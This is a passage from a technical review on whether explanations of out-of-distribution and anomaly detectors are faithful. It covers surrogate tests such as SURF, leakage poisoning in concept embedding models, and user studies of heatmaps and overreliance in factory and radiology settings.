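If the classifier gives an alert a probability of 0.90 and the average after replacing the top feature is 0.40, then $\Delta_1$ is 0.50.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that deletion tests are unreliable for concepts. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the real data, and a network can behave unpredictably on such inputs.

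This problem is even worse for an OOD detector, because it is supposed to react to unrealistic inputs. Suppose a heatmap correctly marks an unfamiliar animal in a street scene, and a researcher covers the animal with a grey square. The detector's score should rise, but it may fall because the square is unusual too, and the correct heatmap would then fail the test. Filling the area with a plausible background avoids the square but makes the result depend on the model that generates the background, as D'Amicantonio and Bondarev found with video.

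### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

A surrogate test computes an output from the explanation by a fixed procedure, called the surrogate, and compares it with the model's real output, without changing the input. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be simple because it represents the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the output. It should also use every part of the explanation, and the comparison should cover all the classes.

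Their own test, SURF, adds up the concept scores $v_{i,k}(x)$ for class $i$, weighted by the importances $\alpha_{i,k}$ that the explanation assigns to them:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\,v_{i,k}(x)$$

Two concepts with scores of 3 and 1 and importances of 2 and 0.5 give a surrogate logit of 6.5. If the classifier's logit is 9, the error is 2.5. SURF averages these errors over all classes. It also converts both sets of logits to probabilities and takes half the sum of their absolute differences. If the classifier's probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the surrogate's are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the probability error is 0.3. Comparing only the top class would miss this error, because the same class ranks first in both.

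Kumar and Ahuja checked SURF and two older tests on a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. The older tests were introduced with the concept methods ICE and ConceptSHAP, and ConceptSHAP's is the classification completeness of Yeh and colleagues. Kumar and Ahuja built a perfect explanation from the weights of the network's final layer, then randomised the importances, and then the concepts as well. A sound test should give a larger error after each step. The table gives the probability error.

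| Test | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's test | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's test | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's test ignores importances, so it could not detect that they were random. ConceptSHAP's test scored a random explanation far above a perfect one. It trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the features, and that network evidently learned to recover the classes from random directions. Its failure on the perfect explanation probably reflects poor training, since those concept scores contain the logits up to a scale factor. SURF had an advantage because the perfect explanation has the linear form that SURF assumes. Even so, the last column is a reason for caution about any measure that trains a network to rebuild features, including detection completeness.

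Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven methods, each limited to five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. In a separate test on estimating age from faces, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's own estimate by 3.7 years on average. Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent a concept by several directions instead of one, and their gains soon levelled off.

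Most of these methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts describe images of other classes badly. This cause of error matters particularly for OOD detection because an OOD image belongs to none of the classes. The errors could well be larger on OOD images, though Kumar and Ahuja did not test this.

SURF applies to a classifier's final layer, not to a detector's score. A detector such as SAID doesn't need a surrogate for its whole calculation, because its formula is known. The part that the user sees does need testing. Developers could recompute the score from the displayed items alone and count how often the recomputed score leads to the same decision as the full score. Agreement might be poor for STOOD-X, which displays two of its 500 neighbours.

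### Concepts that don't match their labels

Some models build concepts into the prediction itself, so they need no separate explanation. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reviews how these models fail. Even when people supply the concept labels, the concept values can encode other information, a problem known as leakage. The value for "striped" may then help predict the class for reasons unrelated to stripes. The concept values may also depend little on the part of the image that contains the concept. In one study that Sinha and Zhang cite, researchers masked that part, and the models still produced values for the concept.

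An attacker can make small changes to an image that add concepts to the explanation or remove them from it without changing the predicted class. Correcting a wrong concept by hand sometimes fixes the prediction, but not always. Many models also treat concepts as independent when they are not.

Models that find their own concepts may assign quite different concepts even to two images of the same class. One such model, trained on dashboard-camera footage, relied mainly on the background and neglected red lights. Sinha and Zhang also report that these models lose more accuracy in exchange for interpretability than other approaches do.

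A detector built on concepts would inherit these faults. If its "wheels" unit responds to tarmac instead of wheels, the detector could accept an unfamiliar object on a road as in-distribution and list "wheels" as a reason.

### A scooter among bicycles

Suppose a detector represents bicycles with four concepts: wheels, handlebars, saddle and pedals. Its training data contained no electric scooters. A scooter has wheels and handlebars, so its code is (1, 1, 0, 0), and its cosine similarity to a typical bicycle, (1, 1, 1, 1), is 0.71. If the threshold is 0.8, the detector flags the scooter and lists the saddle and pedals as missing.

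That report is true, but it omits the board the rider stands on, because no training image had one and the detector has no unit for it. A bicycle half hidden behind a hedge could produce the same code, score and explanation. The operator should treat the two cases differently but can't tell them apart from the explanation.

Dietterich and Guyer proposed that many detectors work this way. Their familiarity hypothesis, as *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes it, is that such detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. They studied occlusion as one resulting weakness, since a hidden part looks like a missing part. The opposite error is also possible, as a scooter with a seat and pedal-like footrests would activate all four units and pass as a bicycle. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that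 detectors relying only on familiar features will consistently miss anomalies whose novelty the pretrained features capture badly.

SAID's labels fitted OOD images less often than ID images, so its report on the scooter might also include concepts that don't fit. A residual like ViM's could show that something remains unexplained, but not what it is. A word-based detector could identify the scooter if "scooter" is on its list.

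### Leakage poisoning

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from an image and then predicts the class from those concepts. An expert who spots a wrong concept can correct it, and the model updates its answer. Concept lists are rarely complete, so newer versions let extra information from the image bypass the concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, studied how this bypass affects accuracy on shifted inputs. They added specks of noise to test images and simulated an expert who gradually replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones. In the plain bottleneck model, accuracy on the noisy images rose to match accuracy on clean ones, because each correction overwrites the model's value with a constant. In concept embedding models (CEMs), which have a bypass, accuracy on noisy images stayed well below accuracy on clean ones even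 after the expert had corrected every concept, because noise still got in through the bypass. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

This is a clear failure of faithfulness, because an expert could correct every concept on the screen and the answer would still depend on something not shown there.

Removing the bypass is costly when concepts are missing. On clean pictures of 200 bird species, with only a quarter of the 112 concepts available, the plain model classified 56.5% of images correctly, CEM 74.4% and an ordinary network 71.4%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own model, MixCEM, keeps the bypass but turns it down when a concept prediction is uncertain:

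$$c_i=\bar c_i+\big(1-H(\hat p_i)\big)\,r_i(x)$$

Here $\bar c_i$ is a fixed vector for concept $i$, $r_i(x)$ is the bypass, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted probability. The entropy is 1 at a probability of 0.5, so none of the bypass gets through, and 0 at complete certainty. At a probability of 0.99 the entropy is 0.08, so 92% of the bypass gets through.

MixCEM matched CEM's accuracy on the clean bird images, at 74.5%, and gained more from corrections on noisy ones. Without corrections, it was still fragile. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, it classified 29.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 24.1% for CEM.

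The shifts in these experiments were mainly noise, blur and similar changes to familiar classes, and no real experts took part. MixCEM's safeguard might fail on a new class, because the model could recognise the scooter's wheels and handlebars with confidence, and the bypass would then stay open for those concepts.

A bypass that behaves strangely on unfamiliar inputs can help a detector, though. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' plots, CEM's internal values for clean and noisy images remained apart even after every correction. A detector could use that difference to improve its accuracy, but it would then be relying on the part of the model without named concepts.

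### People checking a real anomaly detector

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiment on whether explanations help people. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers approved or rejected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. A detector trained only on faultless boards gave each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, and the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. Everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and 26 workers, chosen at random, also received a heatmap showing where the board differed from faultless ones.

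In a second experiment with the same design, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. It is only indirect evidence about out-of-distribution detectors, because the scores came from a classifier trained on labelled diseases. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of normal images that people judged correctly and the share of abnormal images that they judged correctly.

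| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps clearly helped the factory workers, who took about five seconds per board with or without them. However, the gain on wrong verdicts, from 86.4% to 96.9%, is based on only five detector mistakes, so it amounts to about half a board per worker. The radiologists overruled wrong verdicts less often when they had the heatmap.

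Workers who saw only the score did worse than the detector alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so they would have done better by always accepting its verdicts. Much of the heatmap's benefit therefore came from helping people accept correct verdicts, although 73% of the workers who had it outperformed the detector.

The experiment does not show that the heatmaps were faithful, because a worker who sees a bright spot over a missing component can check that component whether or not the spot reflects how the detector reached its score. Circuit boards also suit heatmaps unusually well, since defects are local and every board of a type should look the same. For a photograph of an unknown animal, the heatmap might highlight the whole picture.

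Other studies of people using anomaly detectors that come with explanations are case studies without a control group. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019), experts reviewed 114 unusual warranty claims using charts of the features responsible, and the four the researchers interviewed found the charts helpful. In *Autoencoders for strategic decision support* (2020), a panel of experts objected to none of the detector's assessments, which could mean either that the detector was right or that its explanations were persuasive. No one appears to have run a controlled experiment with people on detectors that flag new classes in photographs.

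### When explanations make people too trusting

The nearest evidence comes from explanations of other image classifiers. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found benefits in some, but no effect or harm in many others. When people judged images with an AI's help, heatmaps usually helped only if the AI was right. The choice of heatmap method made little difference, and automated scores of heatmap quality usually did not match the results from people. The review includes HIVE (Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested how well people can use visual explanations. Müller cites it as an example of heatmaps that raised trust in the AI without improving the decisions people made with it.

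*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) shows how a wrong explanation can do harm. Participants looked for faulty bars in pictures of chocolate moulds. A simulated AI drew boxes to mark the faults, but sometimes boxed an intact area when the fault was elsewhere. Boxes made people faster, and accurate boxes helped them find faults. With a misplaced box, people were more likely to miss the fault, even though the AI had correctly told them there was one. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould.

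Written explanations can have a similar effect. In the drone experiment, Nguyen and colleagues asked 57 people to check 20 alerts, six of which were wrong. One group saw only the classifier's verdict, another also had a dashboard of explanations, and a third could question a chatbot that used the same evidence. Their accuracy was 62%, 74% and 71% respectively. Always agreeing with the classifier would have scored 70%, slightly less than either group with explanations. When participants had been right at first and the classifier was wrong, those without explanations kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 29% for the dashboard group and 11% for the chatbot group. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites similar findings and argues that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence.

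People may be more sceptical of an AI's predictions on unfamiliar cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had people predict reoffending and identify professions from short biographies with an AI's help. People working with the AI generally did worse than the AI alone on ID cases, but the gap was smaller on OOD cases. In the reoffending task, they agreed with fewer of the AI's mistakes when the case was OOD. When they could change the inputs and see how the prediction changed, they found the AI's help more useful, but their decisions did not improve. No detector told them which cases were OOD, so the study does not show whether flagging those cases with an explanation would have helped.

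A better experiment on OOD detectors would include a placebo. One group would see the score, a second would see the real explanation, and a third would see the placebo, an equally polished explanation taken from a different image. If the third group did as well as the second, any benefit would come from persuasion. The images should include new classes and a realistic share of false alarms.

### Developers, operators and safety assessors

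Developers want to know why a detector keeps making the same kind of mistake. They have time to examine many images and can test an explanation by suppressing a unit and rerunning the detector, so prototypes and each unit's exact contribution suit them, even in long lists. Faithfulness matters most for this work, because a wrong explanation leads to a useless repair. The panel in *Autoencoders for strategic decision support* made the kind of discovery developers hope for when it found a data-quality problem while looking through deviations feature by feature. But people searching for problems can miss them. In the first study of *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), 43 participants looked for biases in an image classifier and found its reliance on colour less often than its reliance on the position of an animal's legs.

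An operator handling one alarm may have only a few seconds. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) warns that an analyst with too much information can overlook a real anomaly, and proposes revealing as few features as possible. It tested this only on simulated analysts. For a local defect, a heatmap beside a normal example is the best-supported choice, although the heatmap shows only where the anomaly is, not its cause or type. A sample explanation in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes this caveat for the user. For a new kind of object, the closest training image and one or two missing or unexpected features would probably be more useful, though that is untested. Asking operators to record their own judgement first might reduce overreliance.

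When operators see only flagged inputs, explanations cannot help them with inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. The Siemens workers avoided this problem because they inspected every board, including two defective ones that the detector had passed.

Missed inputs are the main concern of a safety assessor, who has to decide whether an organisation should use the detector. Choi and colleagues suggest that concept explanations can support this decision by showing whether an error is understandable or a sign that the detector is misbehaving. But a few examples are weak evidence, because the developer can pick the ones that look sensible. An account of the whole detector, such as Kirchheim and colleagues' written rules or a complete list of concepts, is more useful to an assessor. The assessor also needs tests that measure the error rate for each kind of shift, because explanations don't provide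 it.
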